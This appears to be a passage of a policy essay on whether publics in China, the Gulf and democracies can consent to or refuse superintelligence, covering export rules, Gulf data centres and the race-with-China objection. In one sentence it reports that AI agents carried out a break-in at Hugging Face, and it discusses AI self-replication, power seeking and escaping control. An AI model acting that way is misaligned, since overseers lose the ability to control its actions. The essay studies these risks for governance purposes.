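If China's leading scientists concluded that a superintelligence would be safe and controllable, a factory worker might still oppose it because it would take her job, and a Uyghur might oppose it because the police would have it first. The five Beijing red lines don't cover unemployment or state surveillance. The students at Tsinghua and Peking University ranked surveillance above existential risk, so even people close to these scientists may have different priorities.

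Some of the signatories also have something to gain. Company executives could become very rich from advanced AI, and professors could get larger laboratories, so Dulany's complaint about Parliament applies to them.

Scientists can therefore refuse on the public's behalf much more credibly than they can agree. Hardly anyone wants a superintelligence that escapes control, so if scientists say it might, they can reasonably assume the public would refuse too. If they say it is safe, that meets only the Statement's first condition, and the public may still refuse, as it did with GM rice. Treating the scientists' approval as the public's would use one group's opinion to meet both conditions.

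The scientists have not claimed a mandate to speak for the public, and the Beijing, Venice and London statements don't ask governments to seek one. The London statement warns that an AI catastrophe would destroy public trust in the technology, a warning that treats the public as people who must be kept willing to use AI. Burke himself doubted that virtual representation could last long unless the people represented this way also had some real representatives.

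It is also unclear how freely the scientists could refuse. Yao and Lao Dongyan, the law professor whose social media account the authorities suspended, both work at Tsinghua. Yao warns that machines might harm people, while Lao warned about how the state might use them. Xi now says that AI must stay under human control, so Yao's warnings fit official policy and don't show what would happen to him if he opposed a superintelligence project Xi had approved.

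In 1957 an earlier Tsinghua professor, the hydrologist Huang Wanli, opposed a project that the leadership wanted. He argued that silt would ruin the planned Sanmenxia dam on the Yellow River. The authorities branded him a rightist and took away his teaching post. The reservoir began filling with silt almost as soon as the dam was finished, and engineers had to rebuild the dam. China is much less brutal towards scientists today, but they still may not be able to oppose a national AI project safely.

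### How much of their advice has China taken?

The clearest influence is on Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a consultancy whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that warn when it is getting close. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, which are all on the Beijing list, as well as manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between systems. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against the framework.

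This is a real achievement, because developers can test whether a model has crossed a yellow line, whereas "unduly" seeking power is hard to measure. But the framework is guidance that other developers may ignore. The laboratory's director also promotes a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission praised this idea in 2025, perhaps partly because it lets capabilities keep rising.

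Similar concerns now appear in national documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) follows them through the yearly AI safety framework from the standards body TC260. The first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

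TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats self-improvement as purely hypothetical. Its preface describes AI as already showing a tendency to accelerate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

The first framework came out six months after the Beijing red lines and raises two of the same main concerns, replication and power seeking. The timing suggests a connection, but the drafters could have found both concerns in Western writing on AI, where they had been common for years. China Daily offers better evidence. The Cyberspace Administration's website published a commentary on the 2025 framework by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote that the framework protects humanity's long-term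 survival.

It is unclear how much any of this would restrain a developer. Framework 3.0 makes promoting AI innovation its top priority. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), accepts that the framework isn't mandatory, although regulators can use it as a yardstick. The state was also closely involved in the drafting. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration itself, alongside unnamed research institutes and companies.

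The scientists' most demanding requests have had less success. In Beijing, they asked for governments to register large training runs, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt research that a company keeps in-house. In Venice, they proposed that experts could hold up further training, which would directly affect a superintelligence project, but China has not adopted the proposal as law.

Other observers also doubt the scientists' power. Geopolitechs judged in 2025 that many academic debates on AI governance had little apparent effect on policy. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank took loss of control seriously but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The warning in *Qiushi* suggests that the events of 2026 may have changed that ranking. The evidence still best fits Lee's view that this community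 has much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Scientists have helped change how China's officials describe the danger, but no Chinese project is known to have stopped because of them.

### What Soviet scientists could and couldn't change

The Beijing statement recalls how scientists and governments cooperated during the Cold War to help avert nuclear war. Soviet scientists did so under a government at least as closed as China's. From 1957 they met Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, which were private discussions of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Communist Party controlled which of them could go.

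In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like these changed Soviet policy. In the 1960s Soviet leaders thought that shooting down incoming missiles was plainly good. American scientists explained to their Soviet colleagues that a defence would push the other side to build more missiles to get through it, and some of those colleagues repeated the argument at home. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defences. Other causes mattered too, including cost and the American lead in the technology.

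Evangelista attributes this to how concentrated power was in the Soviet Union. New ideas had trouble reaching the top, but if the leader accepted one, few people could block it. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped American scientists place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in 1986, something earlier leaders would hardly have considered. If China works in a similar way, a few well-connected scientists could have great influence under one leader and very little under the next.

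Soviet leaders overruled Andrei Sakharov on one nuclear question and may have listened to him on another. He had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, so few scientists had more expertise or access. In 1961 he objected to Nikita Khrushchev's plan to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him in front of senior colleagues to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests went ahead within weeks. A year later Sakharov urged a minister to pursue a ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. The 1963 test ban treaty took that form, and Sakharov believed he had helped, although the Americans had already proposed the same thing.

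He lost his access when he took his argument to the public. In 1968 his essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulated in secret copies and appeared in the *New York Times*, and the government removed him from weapons work. In 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, it banished him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years. Scientists who kept their objections inside official channels were generally safer, but the public could learn little from them.

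Access to leaders can also help scientists who want to build something dangerous. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped persuade the leadership to greatly expand its secret work on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty to ban. A Chinese scientist who believed that superintelligence would secure the country's future could use a Politburo briefing in the same way, and the public would not hear about it.

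Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986. Two months later, at an international forum there, Sakharov argued that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to American missile defence. Within weeks Gorbachev dropped that condition for cuts to medium-range missiles, though some of his advisers had wanted the same. In 1989 Sakharov won a seat in the new Soviet parliament, but it was one reserved for the Academy of Sciences, so even then his voters were other scientists.

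## Whose consent counts when a Gulf monarchy hosts the computers?

China's leading AI scientists at least belong to the same country as the public they might speak for. In the largest Gulf projects, an American company develops the models, a company close to the ruling family builds the data centre, and many or most of the people living nearby are foreigners. Anyone asking whether the public has bought in must first decide which public they mean.

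Whose consent counts depends largely on whether a country hosts the computers or develops the AI trained on them. A host supplies land, buildings and electricity, while a developer decides what to train and when to stop. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have their own models, such as Falcon and ALLaM, but these are well behind the best American and Chinese ones, so for now both countries are mainly hosts.

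### What the Gulf has built so far

The UAE's main project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1,000-megawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* names the Emirati AI company G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. The cluster is the first part of a 5,000-megawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents as the largest of its kind outside the United States. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

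On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still listed no operating capacity there. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and the full 1,000 for January 2028, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

Iran has done more to change the plan than any Emirati objector. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. People familiar with the plans expect the UAE to spread the later phases over several sites, install air defences and put some buildings underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

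Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 with money from the state's Public Investment Fund. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain wants to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. It has a long way to go, as Saudi data centres of every kind had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*).

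| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | Under construction, first 200 MW due by the end of the year | OpenAI |
| Rest of the UAE campus | 4,000 MW | Plans under revision | Not announced |
| Humain's national programme | 1,900 MW by 2030, over 6,000 MW by 2034 | First sites due in 2026, with up to 100 MW | Humain's customers |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | xAI |
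| Humain and Amazon | Up to 150,000 AI chips | Announced in November 2025 | Customers of both companies |

Some of this capacity will only run finished models, for example in Emirati government offices, which doesn't amount to building superintelligence. But Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) lists training among the plans for the Riyadh site, and a cluster that runs models for the public this year could train a new one next year.

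### Who may have the chips

The US government decides who in the Gulf may receive Nvidia's most advanced chips. Since July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has allowed UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, to receive them without a licence. The same exemption covers eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

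G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also don't need a licence, but their approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies or US officials renew it. Hancock reports that G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to US companies.

Saudi Arabia does not have this status. Humain's chief executive acknowledged in Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) that the company's chip supply depended on US approval. Washington cleared 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for Humain that November, according to the website Saudi Compute.

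### Four publics, four answers

At least four groups could claim to be the public whose support matters for a project like Stargate UAE: Emirati citizens, the migrants who make up most of the UAE's population, the American public, and everyone a superintelligence could harm.

The UAE has about 11.3 million residents. The government last published a count of its citizens in 2010, when there were about 948,000, and estimates now put them at roughly a tenth of the population. If 90% of 1.1 million citizens supported a project but only 40% of 10.2 million migrants did, about 45% of all residents would support it. Whether to count only citizens or all residents matters less in Saudi Arabia, because citizens are a little over half of its 35 million people.

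One reason to count migrants is that the buy-in condition is about support for a dangerous project, not about who should govern. A builder from Kerala can escape bad Emirati labour laws by going home, but a superintelligence could still affect him there. The case for leaving migrants out is respectable. They chose to come, many stay only a few years, and democracies don't let most foreigners vote in national elections either. But foreigners are usually a minority in a democracy, and many can eventually become citizens, which very few migrants in the UAE ever do.

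The four groups don't have the same claim over every decision. Abu Dhabi residents bear the local burdens of hosting the computers, which now include living near a target for Iranian missiles. The site is close to an air base that hosts US troops, according to The Straits Times. Residents have a strong claim to be asked about hosting, regardless of citizenship. They have no better claim than people in Nairobi or Ohio to be asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, since everyone would share the risk. Americans have a special position only because they can vote out the government with the most power over OpenAI.

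### What say do residents have?

The UAE's nearest thing to a parliament is the Federal National Council. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members. An electoral college chooses the other half, but the rulers pick the college too. The college grew from about 6,600 citizens in 2006 to almost 399,000 in 2023, still only about 3.5% of residents. The council can discuss draft laws and suggest changes, but the president and the other rulers can overrule it. Saudi Arabia's Shura Council has a similar advisory role, and the king appoints all 150 members.

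People can also petition their rulers in person. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law opens the courts of the king and the crown prince to anyone with a complaint. This may work quite well for someone whom a hospital has refused to treat, but it is less suitable for complaints that an AI company endangers humanity when the crown prince launched that company.

Collective petitions are riskier. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis asked the president for a fully elected council with real power to make laws. Within weeks the authorities arrested five activists, including Ahmed Mansoor, who had signed the petition. A court convicted them of insulting the country's leaders, and the president pardoned them almost immediately. Police arrested Mansoor again in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for his social media posts.

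Migrants have even less protection. In July 2024 an Emirati court gave 57 Bangladeshis long prison sentences, three of them for life, for demonstrating in the UAE against the government of Bangladesh. The president pardoned them that September.

Objecting to a building site can be dangerous too. In 2020 Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti posted videos refusing to leave his home to make way for Neom, a new city financed by the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain. Saudi security forces shot him dead and said he had fired first. Courts later sentenced three other men from his tribe to death. Xiamen's homeowners took a much smaller risk when they marched against their chemical plant.

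Kuwait is the Gulf state where representatives have had the most power over large investments. In 2008 its elected parliament pressured the government into cancelling a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical, and Kuwait later paid about $2.2 billion in damages. But the parliament had this power only as long as the emir allowed it to sit, and in 2024 he dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

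Surveys suggest that people in the Gulf like AI. In the 2022 Ipsos poll that put China first, Saudi Arabia came second, with 76% agreeing that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. As the Chinese results show, enthusiasm for today's products is poor evidence of support for superintelligence. In the UAE, online surveys also probably miss most labourers living in company housing. There appears to be no published survey of either country's residents about superintelligence, or even about hosting foreign companies' AI.

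### Could a developer escape by moving?

If the United States adopted a buy-in condition, an American company might move its training to a country without one, and the Gulf would be an obvious choice. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the two most competitive places for AI data centres, mainly because projects there start up fastest. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, and that a company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity to avoid that delay. A buy-in condition could delay a project for much longer than a year.

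Residents' lack of a say is probably one reason the UAE can build data centres quickly. Political opposition is now helping to slow their construction in the United States, while nobody in Abu Dhabi can organise a campaign against one. Requiring public buy-in only in democracies would increase the UAE's advantage.

But moving would be difficult in the next few years. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and Stargate UAE has barely started. War could also cancel out the UAE's advantage. In the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a delay of a year and a half drops it to fourth place. A US law could also apply to American companies abroad. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has prohibited them from bribing foreign officials since 1977.

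A company that wanted to get around such a law would do better to let someone else finish training the system. G42 or a UAE government agency could hire the researchers and use chips it already had. The researchers might not have to start again, because a partly trained model is a very large file that can be copied. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States formally dropped a special export category for such files in November 2026, after announcing in 2025 that it would not enforce it.

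### What Gulf money can buy

Gulf rulers could also influence superintelligence by owning part of the companies that develop it. Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. In a leaked memo to staff in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted this would probably enrich dictators, but he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes his remark that it is hard to run a business on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success."

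Amodei was willing to take Gulf money but still opposed putting large training clusters in the Gulf, because that would give authoritarian governments control over a dangerous technology. He wanted investors to hold purely financial stakes that gave them no leverage, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. He also acknowledged in the memo that a company hoping for the next investment may find it harder to refuse an investor's requests.

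Qatar's state fund has since invested in Anthropic three times, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. The last of these rounds valued the company at $965 billion, so even $10 billion would have bought only about 1% of it. Anthropic also planned to keep a body of trustees who own no ordinary shares but elect most of the board. Qatar therefore has very little formal power over what Anthropic builds.

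A government is more likely to influence an AI company when it has several roles at once. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He controls G42 and chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that has put money into OpenAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes agreements on energy, investment and public services that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi in late 2026, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. OpenAI would find it hard to offend a government that hosted its computers, bought its services and owned shares in it.

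Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom, according to Hancock.

Gulf funds would probably oppose a ban, as other investors would, because they would all lose money if it stopped the companies they own. But the Abu Dhabi government, unlike a pension fund in Toronto, could also offer a company a place to continue its work.

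### Does American law keep the decision in America?

The usual reply to both worries is that the important decisions stay under American law, because the developers are headquartered in the United States and the chips come from an American company. This reply has considerable merit, since the need for chips currently pulls Gulf companies towards American control. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and G42 might sell a majority stake to keep its supply of chips.

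The US government couldn't easily get the chips back once they were in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's oil industry began with an American concession in 1933, and by 1980 the state had bought out Aramco's American owners. A Gulf ruler would gain less from taking over a data centre than from taking over an oil field, because oil keeps its value in the ground, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years and the United States could refuse to replace them. The threat of refusal works well against a slow takeover, but it would do little to deter a ruler who expects to have a superintelligence within months.

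American control also does nothing for public buy-in unless American law requires that buy-in. Under the July rule, US officials judge new applicants by national security and foreign policy. The rule contains nothing about public support or how safely anyone trains a model. US officials may have other interests too. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, and that the July rule promised a favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. This doesn't prove that the investment led to the promise, but Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule.

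### Developer, site or chips?

A buy-in condition could apply to the company that develops the system, the place where it trains it, or the chips it uses.

Requiring consent from the people who live near the computers would let a developer choose its public, even though this option sounds the most democratic. If Americans refused, OpenAI could look for a country whose ruler would announce that his people agreed, and where nobody could safely contradict him.

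Attaching the consent requirement to the developer avoids this, because the developer makes the decision and would need the same approval wherever it trained. But it is hard to decide what counts as the developer's home. If G42 became an American company, the relevant public would change from Emiratis to Americans even if the computers stayed where they were.

Chips are the easiest to follow, since so few companies make the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule of this kind that the United States has already written to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, but only because a presidential order replaced the term. It covers data centres anywhere in the world, depends on where the customer is headquartered, and still applies if the use of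 the chips changes after export. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts linked data centres together, so nobody can avoid its limit on computing power by splitting up the work. That limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE to match 253,000 of them.

A similar rule could forbid anyone to use the chips for a superintelligence project that lacked public support. It would not cover chips made without American technology, and the US government would decide what counted as support.

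It is probably best to place the condition on the developer and use the chips to enforce it, including against a host government that took over the work. Residents would have a separate say over the burdens of hosting. People in Abu Dhabi could then refuse to live beside a military target, but their agreement to do so would not release OpenAI from a ban.

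## Does a buy-in condition tie the hands only of democracies?

Even if American law held OpenAI to a ban wherever it trained its models, Chinese companies could carry on. People raise this objection to almost every proposal for stopping or slowing AI. It is especially awkward for the buy-in condition, because a government that doesn't answer to its public can simply announce that the public agrees.

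### The objection, premise by premise

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known version of this objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if companies in every democracy stopped or slowed AI development, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop, because AI promises so much money and military power and a ban would be so hard to enforce.

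He was not writing about public consent, but his argument extends to it easily:

1. A buy-in condition would delay superintelligence, perhaps for good, in any country that respected it.
2. Democracies would respect it, because courts, journalists and voters could hold the government to it. Authoritarian states would ignore it, or claim public support that they had never honestly measured.
3. Authoritarian states would go on developing AI while democracies waited, and nobody could make them stop.
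4. An authoritarian state might therefore build superintelligence first, which would give it a decisive advantage over everyone else.
5. That would be worse than a democracy building superintelligence without its public's agreement.

If all five premises are true, a democracy should reject the condition unless it really binds authoritarian states as well.

Amodei accepts some delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wants the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. In January he had described the resulting lead as a buffer that democracies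 could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

The size of that buffer limits the public's power to refuse. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarises Amodei's rule as allowing democracies to slow down only by as much as they lead. If the lead were nine months, people would have nine months to agree, and companies would then go ahead regardless. Amodei wants society to have a say in how AI is used and welcomes more time for public deliberation. But under his rule, the public could influence how companies build powerful AI without being able to stop them.

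In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be made safe. So even he does not treat the race with China as a conclusive reason to continue, and his case depends on a judgement about safety that the public has not been asked to share.

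### Both governments refuse

President Trump rejected the September proposal the day after it appeared. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for warning about things that would not happen. He said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins".

China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied a day later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI".

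The Chinese complaint has some force, however state media used it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's position reflects current geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the meantime, each government can use the other as its excuse. Trump's refusal gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt that the United States would ever stop, and their refusal gives him the same reason to doubt China.

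The objection can also be raised against proposals milder than a ban. Amodei proposed only a slower pace, but the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same charge against him that he makes against people who want to stop.

### When would racing be worse than stopping?

These numbers are invented, only to show which assumptions matter. Suppose that, for a democracy, winning the race has a value of +10, losing it has a value of −10, and a catastrophe, such as permanently losing control of a superintelligence, has a value of −1,000.

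If the democracy stops and only the autocracy builds, with an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe, the democracy's expected result is 10% of −1,000 plus 90% of −10, or −109.

If both build and each is equally likely to win, the possible gain and loss from the race cancel out. Only the catastrophe is left, so the expected result is −1,000 times the new risk. Stopping has an expected result of −109, so racing is worse if it raises the risk from 10% to above 10.9%.

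Better odds of winning hardly change this. With an 80% chance of victory, the democracy could accept a risk of up to 11.4%. The cost of losing matters far more:

| Cost of losing | Expected result if only the autocracy builds | Racing is worse once its risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −109 | 10.9% |
| 100 | −190 | 15.2% |
| 500 | −550 | 40.4% |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | Never |

Two people could agree about every technical danger and still disagree about whether to race. Someone who expects losing to mean fewer exports and less influence would accept little extra risk to win. Someone who expects a dictator to rule the world permanently, which might be nearly as bad as extinction, would accept almost any risk to prevent it.

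They could also disagree about whether racing raises the risk at all. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and both finished, the combined risk would be 19%, which makes racing worse in the first two rows. But Amodei expects American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones. Suppose the American risk were 2%, the Chinese risk were 10%, each side were equally likely to win, and only the winner finished. Racing would then carry an average risk of 6%, which makes it better than stopping in every row. Developers in a close race would probably be less careful, though, which would raise both countries' risks.

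### How large is the American lead?

Democracies have a larger lead in chips than in models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but admits that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence. ABC News reported in September that Chinese models were often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. The gap between released models is probably months rather than years. It may be wider between unreleased models, since American companies use some powerful models only internally, but outsiders can't compare those.

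Bauschard notes that, by available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China. Sources count data centres differently, and the number of buildings is a poor measure of the chips inside them, but the US lead is consistent with Anthropic's account.

A democracy that stopped building superintelligence could keep its export controls on chips, including the November 2026 rule that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Any effect of that rule will probably take a while to appear, because the models Chinese companies released this autumn were built with computing power they already had. The controls also can't stop a determined country for ever, since China is developing its own chips. With the controls in place, a pause of a year or two would be much safer than a pause of twenty years.

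An American halt might also slow Chinese laboratories directly. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are even partly right, Chinese developers would progress more slowly without new American models to learn from. They could still catch up with the United States, but to overtake it they would have to make the next advances themselves.

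### Would China really keep going?

The third premise seems more likely to hold for China's laboratories than for its leaders. Laboratories that already aim for AGI would very likely continue if Beijing let them. But if Matt Sheehan is right that the leadership has not concluded that AGI is near, officials have less reason to seek a decisive advantage from it.

In the first row of the table, suppose China had only a 50% chance of building superintelligence after an American halt. The expected result of stopping would improve from −109 to about −55, and racing would be worse than stopping once its risk passed 5.5%. An American halt could also change those odds. Chinese leaders might see an opportunity and speed up. They might equally take the danger more seriously, since the leading country giving up its lead because of it would be more persuasive than a warning from a chief executive who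 also wants to deny them chips.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. That is a good reply to the claim in Amodei's January essay that slowing the technology substantially is "fundamentally untenable". It is a weaker reply to the worry about China, because American regulation can do little to change what Chinese companies find profitable.

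### Would a Chinese lead be decisive?

Amodei supports the fourth premise with a thought experiment in which 50 million people appear in one country in about 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. A national security adviser elsewhere would have good reason to be alarmed, especially if a dictator controlled those people. In September Amodei wrote more specifically that a lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

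Bauschard replies that "leading in AI" could mean many things. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and engineers, and a better model doesn't supply the minerals or assembly lines that a drone fleet needs. A lead of a few months might also disappear with the next release. This is persuasive for today's models but less so for superintelligence, which could presumably design better factories and find ways around shortages, though building the factories would still take time.

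Bauschard asks why, if AI does become powerful enough to make those other advantages irrelevant, we should assume that the country that built it would still control it. Amodei fears both that AI could escape its makers and that China could use it to dominate others. Both fears can be reasonable because nobody knows which will happen, but they can't both come true of the same system at the same time. The more likely someone thinks escape is, the less it should matter to them who builds the system.

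Racing also has a danger that the illustration leaves out. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Chinese leaders might find an overwhelming American lead as threatening as Amodei finds a Chinese one.

### Does it matter that the winner is a democracy?

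The fifth premise makes one claim about safety and another about politics. The safety claim is that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out, is hard to reconcile with that claim. Amodei himself reports similar but less serious incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese laboratories may well be less safe, since they disclose less, but the public evidence doesn't show that American ones are safe enough to justify racing.

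The forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a country's authoritarianism is an internal trait and doesn't show that the country threatens others. On this view, it is better to ask whether the country is aggressive. The objection identifies a real gap in the argument, but past restraint may be poor evidence of what a government would do with superintelligence. Leaders who avoid war because they might lose could behave differently once they were sure of winning.

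Most people in democracies would still have good reason to prefer that their own government won. They could at least vote it out if it misused the technology, as long as elections survived. Amodei worries about that too, and warns that democracies need AI tools to counter autocracies but could turn them on their own citizens.

### Democracies are not asking either

The second premise is that democracies would respect a buy-in condition. So far, the United States has built increasingly powerful AI even though polls such as AP-NORC's from October 2026 show that most adults think AI is developing too fast.

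In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks Congress is unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Amodei's proposals would let companies take much of the initiative, and Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race.

At present, then, no government is bound by a buy-in condition, and fear of China is one of the main reasons American leaders give for keeping it that way. This makes the contrast between democracies and authoritarian states less sharp, because one of the reasons for wanting a democracy to win would be weaker if it won by overriding its public on the most important decision it will ever make. It doesn't refute the objection, which is about what would happen if a democracy adopted the condition.

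### A ban on everyone

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition without naming a country, so its signatories did not ask for a one-sided American ban. In the illustration, the expected result is 0 if both sides stop, which is better than racing or stopping alone. The signatories can therefore accept everything Amodei says about a one-sided halt and still want a halt that applies to every country.

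That answers the objection in principle, but one country has to act first or both have to act together, and a ban that only democracies enforced would be one-sided whatever its text said. The buy-in condition also creates an asymmetry of its own. If both countries stopped and each could start again once its public strongly supported superintelligence, the United States would face months of argument, lawsuits and rival polls. China could publish a survey showing 90% support the following week and still comply with the wording of the agreement.

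The safety condition has less of this problem, because foreign scientists can examine a safety case and reject it more easily than they can find out what a farmer in Anhui really thinks. Even if every country signed a general ban, the buy-in condition would therefore restrain democracies for longer than their rivals unless the ban stopped each government from certifying its own public's consent.

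### An autocracy can stop an industry quickly

Authoritarian governments are capable of restraint, though critics of a superintelligence ban sometimes write as if they were not. In July 2021 China's leaders banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects, and forbade such classes at weekends and during holidays. The industry was worth roughly $100 billion. New Oriental, one of its largest companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year. By early 2022 the number of online companies teaching those subjects had fallen from 263 to 34, according to the education ministry.

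No American president could have done that to a legal industry in a few months. If Xi decided that superintelligence was too dangerous, he could probably stop China's private laboratories in less time than Congress would need to hold hearings on American ones. Large computing clusters are also easier to find than tutors, many of whom kept teaching secretly in private homes at higher prices.

The comparison has limits. Chinese leaders blamed tutoring for exhausting children and discouraging parents from having more of them, and lost little national power by ending it. They would give up much more by stopping a technology that they associate with economic and military strength. The tutoring companies were also private, so the ban is not evidence of whether the leadership would restrain a secret project of its own. An autocracy can also reverse a halt as quickly as it imposed one.

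### Can tied hands help a negotiator?

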